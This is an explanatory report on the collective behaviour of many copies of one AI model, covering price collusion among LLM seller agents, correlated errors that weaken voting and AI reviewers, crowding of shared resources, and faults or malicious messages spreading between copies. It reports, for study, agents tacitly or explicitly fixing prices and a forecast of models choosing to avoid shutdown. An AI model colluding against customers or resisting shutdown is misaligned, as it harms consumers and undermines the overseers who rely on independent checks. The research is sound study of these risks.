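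The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tried five versions and found the same S-shaped curve each time, but the majority force and bias changed enough to move some opinion pairs into or out of the metastable region. The reported shares of 60% and 30% are therefore specific to one prompt and one list of opinions.

Larger groups of agents don't always conform more. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), groups of GPT-4o mini agents discussed a policy that 80% of them privately opposed, under instructions to share their thoughts "while fitting in". Across 30 scenarios, between 55% and 65% conformed, with no clear trend from 10 to 40 agents. However, this is a narrow range of group sizes, and the prompt itself encouraged conformity.

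"Misaligned" has a narrow meaning in this research. Flint and colleagues use it for a group whose choice differs from what its members would prefer individually, which they distinguish from a conflict with human values. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call a group misaligned if it holds the opposite opinion from the one it reaches when it starts evenly split. A group that normally prefers coffee would count as misaligned if it got stuck on tea. None of the three studies gave the copies a harmful action to take, so they don't measure how often a group would settle on one.

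## Does collusion among copies grow or fade with their number?

A copy can gain a lot by breaking with the group in a market, whereas it gained nothing by doing so in the experiments on collective opinion. If all sellers charge a high price, one that lowers its price slightly takes many of the others' customers. Economists expect this temptation to make collusion harder as the number of sellers grows. Copies of one model might be an exception, because they tend to make the same choices without agreeing to.

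### Agreements and high prices without one

Collusion means that sellers who are supposed to compete keep prices above the competitive level for their joint benefit. The competitive price is the one at which no seller can earn more by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' combined profit, serves as a second reference point.

Agents can collude with or without an agreement. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes simulations in which three agents sold the same product and could message each other, with no instruction to cooperate. In one simulation, they agreed to fix prices at the start. In another, one agent tried a higher price, the others quickly followed, and the price rose step by step. Customers are equally badly off in both cases. When sellers raise prices together without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

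High prices alone don't prove even tacit collusion. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) count pricing as collusion only if sellers would punish one that cheats, making cheating unprofitable. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) define it more broadly, as any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design. Most experiments measure only prices and profits, so they show collusion in the broad sense.

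### The textbook condition

Suppose n sellers offer identical goods at the same cost and can together earn a monopoly profit of Π per period. If all charge the monopoly price, each earns Π/n. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent gets almost the whole Π for one period. The others then punish it by charging the competitive price forever, so no seller earns a profit again.

The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and is higher for more patient sellers. A seller that keeps to the high price earns

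Π/n · (1 + δ + δ<sup>2</sup> + …) = (Π/n) / (1 − δ).

Undercutting earns Π once and nothing afterwards. Collusion therefore holds if (Π/n) / (1 − δ) is at least Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain collusion, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, ten need 0.9 and 1,000 need 0.999. With 1,000 sellers, undercutting multiplies a seller's profit for that period by 1,000, so only an extremely patient seller would keep colluding.

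The condition is less strict if the products differ, because an undercutter then can't take every customer. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the general form for two sellers. If a seller earns C per period in the cartel, D in the period when it cheats and N per period under competition, the discount factor must be at least (D − C)/(D − N). The last column below applies this to the simulated market that most of the pricing experiments use, assuming that a cheater picks its most profitable price:

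| Sellers | Discount factor needed, identical goods | Discount factor needed, differing goods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.992 |

On this account, collusion fades as the number of copies grows. Sellers of identical goods with a discount factor of 0.95 can sustain a cartel of at most 20 members. A developer who tested only a few copies would therefore see collusion at its worst. With the database that has a 100-place waiting list, by contrast, the harm appears only in large groups.

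However, the discount factor depends on how often sellers change their prices. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a cartel can sustain up to 21 sellers if they reprice once a year, about 7,500 if they reprice daily, and about 11 million if they reprice every minute. So for software agents, the incentive to cheat may not limit the size of a cartel in practice.

Large groups face other obstacles to collusion. The condition assumes that every seller notices cheating at once, but Keppo and colleagues also model sellers who notice it only some of the time. If we extend their formula to ten sellers of identical goods, the required discount factor rises from 0.9 to about 0.95 when the others notice cheating only half the time. The sellers also have to arrive at a common price. The condition shows only when collusion can last, and sellers patient enough to meet it may still keep competing.

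The same reasoning applies to shared resources. If copies share a server, they may all do best when each limits its requests, but any one copy gains by exceeding its share. Here the operator wants the copies to hold back, and the growing incentive not to makes that harder to achieve.

### Why copies might be different

One reason is that copies share a policy, the rule that determines how they act on what they observe, so they can arrive at the same high price without communicating. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran simulated markets with four sellers and recorded the first price each one set. Every copy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at 3.00 and every copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Both prices are above the monopoly price of 2.05. A thousand copies could coordinate this way as easily as four, and if their shared policy doesn't include undercutting,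 the textbook condition doesn't constrain them.

But sharing a price doesn't always raise profits. In four of the 20 markets made up only of Gemini copies, the price stayed at 3.00, which left each seller with less than half the profit it would have made under competition. Models also differ in how they set opening prices, and GPT-5 nano's varied widely. The policy may also break down if one owner tells its copy to undercut. If each owner independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none does is 98% with two copies but only 0.004% with 1,000.

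A second reason is that one vendor's update can change every copy, and so the behaviour of thousands of sellers, in a day, whereas an ordinary cartel has to win over each member. The sellers are the vendor's customers, so it may prefer a version that earns them more. A test by Keppo and colleagues shows how large the effect could be. Two patient copies of GPT-5 mini settled at an average price of 2.31, but when the prompt told them to avoid collusion, they settled at 1.04, just above cost.

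An update can thus end high prices as well as cause them. A copy's prices also depend on its seller, who decides what data the copy sees and how often it acts. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that these choices can determine whether prices stay high. Copies that saw the raw history of both sellers' prices and set a price every period could keep prices high. Copies that saw summaries of their own profits, and updated a range of possible prices only every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price.

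The third reason is that a copy may expect the others to choose as it does. If all copies think alike, one that considers undercutting might conclude that the rest will undercut too and that nobody will profit. Keeping the price high would then be the better choice however many copies there are, even without a threat of punishment.

In a large group, this argument works only if each copy is nearly certain that all the others will match its choice. Suppose a copy thinks that if it undercuts, all the others will too with probability r, and profits will vanish. Otherwise, it takes the whole market. Undercutting is worth (1 − r)Π on average, compared with Π/n for keeping the high price. The copy should keep the high price only if r is at least 1 − 1/n, the same threshold as before. With 1,000 copies, it has to be 99.9% sure that all 999 others will match its choice. If each of them independently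 has even a 0.1% chance of choosing differently, because of random sampling or a different memory, the probability that all 999 match is only 37%.

The argument also assumes that a copy may treat its own choice as evidence about what the others will choose. One could object that the others choose independently, so undercutting is profitable whatever they do. The pricing experiments don't settle this. Fish and colleagues, for example, didn't tell their agents that the competitor was a computer program, let alone the same model.

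### Experiments with two to five sellers

In the best-known early experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), algorithms repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action through trial and error. Without communicating, the algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually returned to the high price. The algorithms captured about 85% of the possible gain from monopoly pricing with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

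*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) questions how far this applies in practice. It cites a finding that Q-learning algorithms don't collude if they explore enough, and notes that there is no evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning to set prices.

In some of the early pricing experiments with language models, Fish and colleagues had two agents based on GPT-4 compete in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They told the agents to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning cooperation, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. The agents soon reached prices well above the competitive level. Their profits were close to a monopolist's when the prompt stressed long-term profit, while a prompt mentioning that a lower price could increase sales led to lower prices that were still above the competitive level.

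To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset some simulations and replaced an agent's written reasoning with text about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged considerably more. In later versions of the study, they found similar results with GPT-5.2 and in auctions where the winner pays its own bid.

Keppo and colleagues then varied the number of copies. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model, and ran each group size ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. The copies saw their own results and everyone's past prices, and the prompt gave them a discount factor of 0.95. The table compares their prices with the competitive and monopoly prices for each number of sellers:

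| Copies | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Average price reached | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 195 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 208 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 542 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | not within 1,000 |

For five copies, the price is the lowest that any of them charged in the last round, averaged over the ten runs.

Three copies charged more than two and reached the full monopoly price. With four, prices fell and took much longer to settle, and with five they never settled. Keppo and colleagues conclude that more competitors break up collusion, but they somewhat overstate the decline because they compare every group with the competitive price for two sellers. By that measure, prices with two, three, four and five copies were 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. Compared with the competitive price for the actual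 number of sellers, they were 22%, 46%, 23% and 15% above it.

The test for whether prices have settled also becomes stricter as the group grows, because it requires the prices of every pair of sellers to stay within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. Two copies form one pair and five form ten, so some of the delay in settling may come from the test.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared markets of two and three copies over 300 rounds. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 98% of the possible monopoly gain, and three captured 36%. The share fell from 56% to 27% for GPT-5 and from 37% to 19% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The three-copy results come from only six runs per model and varied widely. Most of the smaller open models they tested earned less than they would have under competition, with either two or three copies.

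An experiment's set-up can matter more than the number of sellers. Markets with four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the monopoly gain in Lee's experiment, while those with three copies captured 19% in Lee and Park's. Lee's copies saw a table of the last 20 rounds and kept short notes, and Lee counted only the last 50 of 200 rounds. Lee and Park's copies saw only the latest prices and their total profit, and the results were averaged over all rounds.

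High prices also persisted with five sellers in a different kind of market, where firms chose how much to produce and the price depended on total output (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026, *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*). Firms run by GPT-4 kept output low and prices above the competitive level, both in pairs and in a market of five firms of unequal size. In the five-firm market, the medium and large firms limited their output, while some small ones produced at least as much as they would have under competition. Prices returned to the competitive level when the few largest firms had to choose the output that was best for them given the latest market results.

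None of these experiments showed collusion that appeared only in large groups. The closest result is that prices were higher with three copies than with two, but two copies already charged well above the competitive price. No group had more than five sellers, which is too few to rule out such an effect. Thousands of copies can settle on a shared convention, as in the naming game, but a copy in that game lost points by choosing differently from the others, whereas a copy in a cartel can gain by doing so.

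### The same model or a mixture

If sharing a model makes collusion easier, mixed markets should have lower prices. Lee tested this with four sellers, using four inexpensive models with little or no reasoning. Each combination ran 20 times:

| Sellers | Share of the monopoly gain captured |
|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
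| Four GPT-5 nano | none |
| Two Claude and two Gemini | 92% |
| Two Claude and two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

The market with one copy of each model captured far less than the 40% average for the four single-model markets. But the market with two Claude and two Gemini copies captured more than either model did in its own single-model market, and mixed markets as a whole did not differ significantly from single-model ones. Which models were used mattered more than whether they were the same, so when every seller uses one model, the choice of that model decides the outcome for all customers.

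A low share of the monopoly gain can also result from prices that are too high. GPT-5 nano copies charged 2.62 on average, so far above the monopoly price that they lost many customers. Both the copies and their customers would have been better off with a successful cartel.

### High prices that nobody enforces

Lee's results also suggest that many high prices don't depend on punishment. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini copies lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude copies only 18%. A more aggressive seller could probably have taken their customers with little risk.

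Tran and Yu devised a direct test for punishment. They copy a running market of two sellers, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compare its rival's response with what that rival does in the original. They used the test on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model they had trained in several ways. One version, trained against a rival that always copied the model's last price, kept prices high but didn't respond to a cut. Another, trained against a rival that cheated, learned to match cuts. Two copies of either version earned similar profits, about 96% of the possible gain, but only the second version could enforce the high price, and it did so in just four of nine training runs. Of nine models they tested without extra training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts.

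The textbook condition applies to sellers who weigh the gain from cheating against the punishment. If copies follow a fixed rule and ignore their rivals, there is no reason to expect their behaviour to change at the group size given by that condition.

A fixed rule can look like collusion that fades with numbers. In a trading game that Tran and Yu studied, traders privately learn what an asset is worth and choose how much of it to order. Large orders move the price against them, so a cartel would order less than competing traders. Copies trained against each other learned to order exactly the asset's value. In one version of the game, a competing trader orders 2/√n times the value when there are n traders, which is 1.41 times the value for two traders and exactly the value for four. Two copies that follow the rule therefore appear to collude and four appear to compete, although no copy has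 changed its behaviour or responded to another.

Communication may matter more than the number of agents or whether they share a model. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied markets in which buyers and sellers continuously post offers. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), letting the sellers exchange messages led to far more collusion. They colluded less under the eye of a regulator and more when an authority figure pressed them to. The survey also notes that few studies observe agents trading together in a live market.

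Some evidence comes from real markets with older software. Lee cites research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, which found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits the idea that a pricing system has more effect once all competitors use one, but the finding concerns pairs of sellers, so it doesn't show what happens with many.

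### Competition law and shared pricing systems

Competition law generally targets agreements rather than high prices themselves. If 1,000 shops independently install the same model and it sets high prices, a court may find no agreement between them. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court ruled against customers of Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. It held that the hotels' separate software licences did not restrain competition between them.

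The main American dispute concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues say the federal government's case targets information sharing between competitors. The government and RealPage have settled, but a group of states has argued that the settlement doesn't end their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. LivCor, a landlord owned by Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

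*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has also approved a settlement that gives renters nearly $360 million. Settlements don't establish what the law requires. A trial in the District of Columbia's case might clarify it, but a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

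A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and also forbids pressuring others to adopt the prices it recommends. The first rule requires a conspiracy, so it may not cover shops whose copies of a general-purpose model simply choose the same high price.

Such copies would also differ from the RealPage case if each saw only public prices and its own sales, because competitors would not be sharing confidential information. Companies may still have to answer for what their agents do. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

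Even if a court could hold sellers responsible without an agreement, it would have to decide which sellers to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini copies opened with the highest prices, but Claude and DeepSeek copies charged slightly less and earned more. A rule that punished whoever raised the price would miss the sellers who gained most from the increase.

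## What goes wrong when copies share the same flaws and make the same choices?

Copies that keep prices high earn money for their owners, but copies can also do harm together that benefits nobody, because they all share any flaw in their template and all see the same choice as best. Some of these harms come from faults that a single copy already has and that occur more often when there are many copies. A long enough test of one copy would find these. Other harms can't happen until the group reaches a certain size, so no test of a smaller group would find them.

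### Rare failures become routine

Suppose each copy has a probability p of making a serious mistake on any given day, such as deleting the wrong file, and the copies fail independently. All N copies get through the day with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. For p = 0.0001:

| Copies | Chance of at least one failure per day | Average failures per day |
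|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

Running more copies makes an existing fault occur more often. If one copy would make a mistake about once in 27 years, 10,000 copies would make it about once a day, even though each copy is as reliable as before.

Such a fault takes a long time to appear in tests. A developer needs about 30,000 clean copy-days to show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.0001, by the same reasoning that gave a bound of about 1% from 300 clean runs. For 10,000 copies to have a 99% chance of running for a day without a failure, p must be about one in a million, which takes three million clean copy-days to show.

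In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a given bad behaviour, rather than counting failures. If a model refuses a harmful request 999 times in 1,000, a single try will almost certainly show a refusal, even though the prompt has a 0.1% probability of failure.

Their forecast uses only the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the worst of 1,000 has 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by a third at each further step gives a forecast of about 10<sup>−2.7</sup>, or 0.2%,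 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10<sup>−1.8</sup>, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecast for the single worst prompt was that close in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts was too low in 72%.

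They also forecast how likely a model was to choose misaligned options, such as avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 different system prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points. Forecasts matter most when no test prompt has made the model favour the bad option, and in those cases the error rose to 14 points. The simpler method was nearly as good in those cases, with an error of 18 points.

These experiments used Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are far behind current ones, and drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. Each prompt also went to a model working alone. Copies that write to each other may produce prompts unlike any in the test, which the forecast doesn't cover.

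The formula for N copies also assumes that they fail independently. If they all read the same misleading instruction, they may all fail together. In the most extreme case, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 27 years without a failure and then all fail on the same day. The average is still one failure a day, but a company that can repair one deleted file a day may be unable to repair 10,000 at once.

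### Why more reviewers stop helping

A common defence against errors is to have several copies do the same task and then vote or average their answers. Suppose each copy's error has variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The average of N answers then has an error with variance

σ<sup>2</sup> · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance falls towards zero as copies are added. Otherwise it never falls below ρσ<sup>2</sup>. N copies do only as well as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, and this number never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.9, 10,000 copies do only as well as about 1.1 independent ones.

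The measured correlation between copies of one model can be that high. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions about quantities that can only be estimated. Using a team of 30 copies instead of a single copy reduced error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and their answers to each question had been centred on the right one, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

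The copies had not influenced each other. Their answers to any one question varied independently around the model's typical answer, but that answer was wrong. Averaging removes the variation but leaves the shared error. Three rounds of debate among the copies reduced their disagreement by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so they did not become much more accurate.

Using different models helps somewhat, but their errors are still correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies made forecasts on 568 questions,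 and their errors were several times as correlated as human forecasters' errors typically are.

| Whose errors | Correlation | Number of independent opinions they can never exceed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, estimating quantities | 0.91 | 1.1 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
| Different models, estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.7 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
| Three models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |
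| Nine models, judging sentences | 0.39 | 2.6 | Kohli |
| Human forecasters | 0.1–0.3 | 3–10 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |

Making models more accurate may not solve this problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while wrong answers picked at random would have matched 33% of the time. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even when they came from different companies.

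Correlation also limits what a second reviewer can catch. Suppose two reviewers each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If the second always repeats the first one's errors, the figure is 10%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for reviewers with false-acceptance rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>:

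p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ · √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)) · √(p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)).

They measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between families. In the example, switching to a reviewer from another family would lower the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the same family but halving both error rates would lower it to 2.0%. Family also made little difference in the measurements. Pairs from one family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9%, but under a second way of reading the models' judgements, mixed pairs accepted more.

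Researchers disagree about why models fail together, although the cause makes no difference to someone who relies on the models' vote. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, attributes most shared failures to questions that are hard for every model. Across 27,842 questions, a measure of agreement between models had a median of 0.50, but after Zinner adjusted for difficulty, the median remaining correlation was about zero. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed, and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall. The two results are compatible because Zinner's adjustment infers difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models get a question wrong because they share a misconception, the question counts as hard, even if people find it easy.

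A majority vote can be wrong even when at least one model answers correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Voting also fails when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 frontier models and found that all 67 were wrong on the same 5.2% of questions, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a standard statistical model of correlated errors.

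Shared judgements can also harm the people being judged. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers hiring for the same kind of job, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model and it always ranked applicants the same way, 75% would get none.

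The same number of jobs may still be filled. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that applicants can benefit on average because those with several offers can choose among them. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of exclusion, and argue that the other common objections to it aren't decisive either.

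### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

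In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents. They tested 48 programs that agents using various models had written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115 if failures were independent. Many of the shared faults came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

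Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 of the million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. This improvement is much larger than the 1.7% gain from averaging estimates, probably because these programs came from different agents and models and many of their bugs affected only a few programs.

Voting among programs helps less when the same model wrote them all. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared solutions to 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all the programs, the share was below 30%.

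When copies share a flaw, a unanimous vote of 5,000 of them may be hardly more reliable than one copy's answer. Adding copies doesn't make any answer worse, since a single copy already has the flaw, but an operator may trust the vote far more than one answer.

### Ten suppliers and 10,000 customers

When copies compete for something limited, they can do harm by all making the same choice, even if that choice would be right for any one of them acting alone.

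Suppose 10,000 copies each place one order with one of ten equally good suppliers, and each supplier can fill 1,200 orders. If every copy picks at random, each supplier gets about 1,000 orders, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30. A supplier would run out only if it got over six standard deviations more orders than average, which practically never happens. If every copy instead picks the first supplier on the same list, that supplier gets 10,000 orders and has to refuse 8,800, while the other nine get none.

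A slight tendency to make the same choice is enough to cause trouble. If 2.3% of the copies pick the first supplier on the list and the rest choose at random, that supplier gets more than 1,200 orders.

This failure appears only at scale. Each supplier can fill orders from up to 1,200 copies, so if every copy chooses the same supplier, the overload has an emergence threshold of 1,201 copies. In a trial with 100 copies, the suppliers would fill every order, and the developer would notice the danger only by checking where the orders went.

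Economists study such situations with the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. In Brian Arthur's version, people decide each week whether to go to the bar, which is enjoyable only if it isn't too crowded. Any method of prediction fails once everyone uses it, because if everyone predicts a full bar, they all stay home and it is empty, and if everyone predicts an empty bar, they all go and it is full.

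Identical copies can handle the problem well if they make independent random choices. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, point out that if a resource can serve C of N agents, each can request it with probability C/N. But when copies reason alike from the same history, their requests become correlated. A correlation of ρ between individual choices multiplies the variance of total demand by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. In the supplier example, a correlation of just 0.01 would raise the standard deviation from 30 to about 300, and a supplier with room for 200 extra orders would often run out.

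Mori and Johnson had groups of three or four language-model agents play a game in which they could overload a shared resource. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Random choice would have overloaded it in 26% or 31% of rounds, depending on the set-up. The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak because the runs also differed in other ways.

### Experiments on crowding

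A larger experiment shows how much the outcome can depend on one sentence. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads on each of 60 simulated days. If n of the 50 take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so an even split gives everyone a trip of 60 minutes. The copies remembered their own last five trips and got one of four daily reports:

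| Daily report | Average trip | What the copies did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | Split unevenly, with much switching |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 minutes | Stayed near an even split |
| The same, with a warning that many drivers might switch to that road | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on one road |

With the warning, the copies avoided the emptier road because they expected the others to take it. On a day with 47 copies on one road and three on the other, any one of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. Few did, and the jam was still there when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

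Human groups that got the same tip and warning continued to split almost evenly between the roads. When 15 copies shared the roads with five people, the people increasingly took the road that the copies avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 minutes for the copies.

The permanent jam didn't occur with every model. Claude Haiku and Gemini models also moved away from the recommended road after the warning, but didn't lock onto the other one. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning on didn't fully lock onto one road either. Warning only some of the copies worked better than warning none or all, because the warned copies avoided the road that the others favoured.

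Copies also struggle to make different choices when they are rewarded for it. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked pairs of copies from 16 models to name something, such as a city. When rewarded for matching, copies gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When rewarded for giving different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with only 4% for people. Telling the copies that they were paired with an identical copy made little difference. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) suggests that this happens because copies with the same information and reasoning have no basis for deciding which copy should do what.

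Being the best model may therefore stop paying once many competitors use it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied a game in which agents pick one of two sides and the smaller side wins. Suppose the ordinary agents lean towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and the better model spots this and picks the other side with probability q. If a share f of the agents use the better model, the two groups balance when 2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f. This gives a critical share of

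f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the critical share is 25%. Above that share, users of the better model end up on the crowded side and lose.

Chong and colleagues tested this with 11 agents, mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the weaker Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small and uncertain advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. The researchers then gave each agent a private random number that it could use to vary its choice. This didn't restore the advantage, and few choices followed the number. The experiment is only a pilot because it used so few agents and one pair of models.

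*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) compared groups of seven small agents and found that identical agents that learned from experience did worst, because they could all move together. The paper still recommends identical, simple software when resources are so scarce that fewer than about half of the agents can be served at once. However, that advice is based on a calculated baseline in which each identical agent chooses at random with the right probability, so it supports independent choices more than it supports identical copies.

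Markets can correct some crowding. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), simulated freight-booking agents crowded onto one carrier on the first day, then capacity limits and rising prices spread the demand. This correction takes time and requires price or availability to respond to demand. Small websites often have neither the time nor such a response. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) cites a real case in which programs collecting AI training data sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some went offline, although nobody intended an attack.

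### Faults that spread from copy to copy

Crowding happens when copies make the same choice at the same time. A fault, whether an accidental error or a malicious message, can also start in one copy and reach the others through messages, shared files or a common memory. Unlike the opinion shifts described earlier, this spread doesn't require a majority, since one affected copy may be enough to affect another.

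Whether the fault grows depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of others that each affected copy goes on to affect. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a simple version,

R = k · p,

where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the probability that a reader both acts on it and passes it on.

If R is below 1, the fault dies out. A fault that starts in one copy affects 1/(1 − R) copies on average, including the first. That is two copies for R = 0.5 and ten for R = 0.9. The size of the group hardly changes these averages. If R is above 1, the fault can keep spreading until it runs short of unaffected copies. In the simplest epidemic model, a fault with R = 2 dies out early about 20% of the time and otherwise reaches about 80% of the group.

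The effect of adding copies depends on the channel. If each copy writes to the same five colleagues however large the group becomes, k stays at five and so does the risk that a fault takes off. On a message board that every copy reads, k is N − 1 and grows with the group. With a one-in-1,000 chance that a reader passes the fault on:

| Copies reading the board | R | Typical result of one faulty message |
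|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | Affects about 0.1 other copies on average |
| 1,001 | 1 | On the borderline |
| 5,001 | 5 | Almost always reaches nearly the whole group |

Faults already spread through fixed contacts in small systems, and this happens more often as the number of copies grows because more copies can start it. Spread through a shared board becomes a problem only at scale, so in a trial with 100 copies, faults would appear to fade away on their own.

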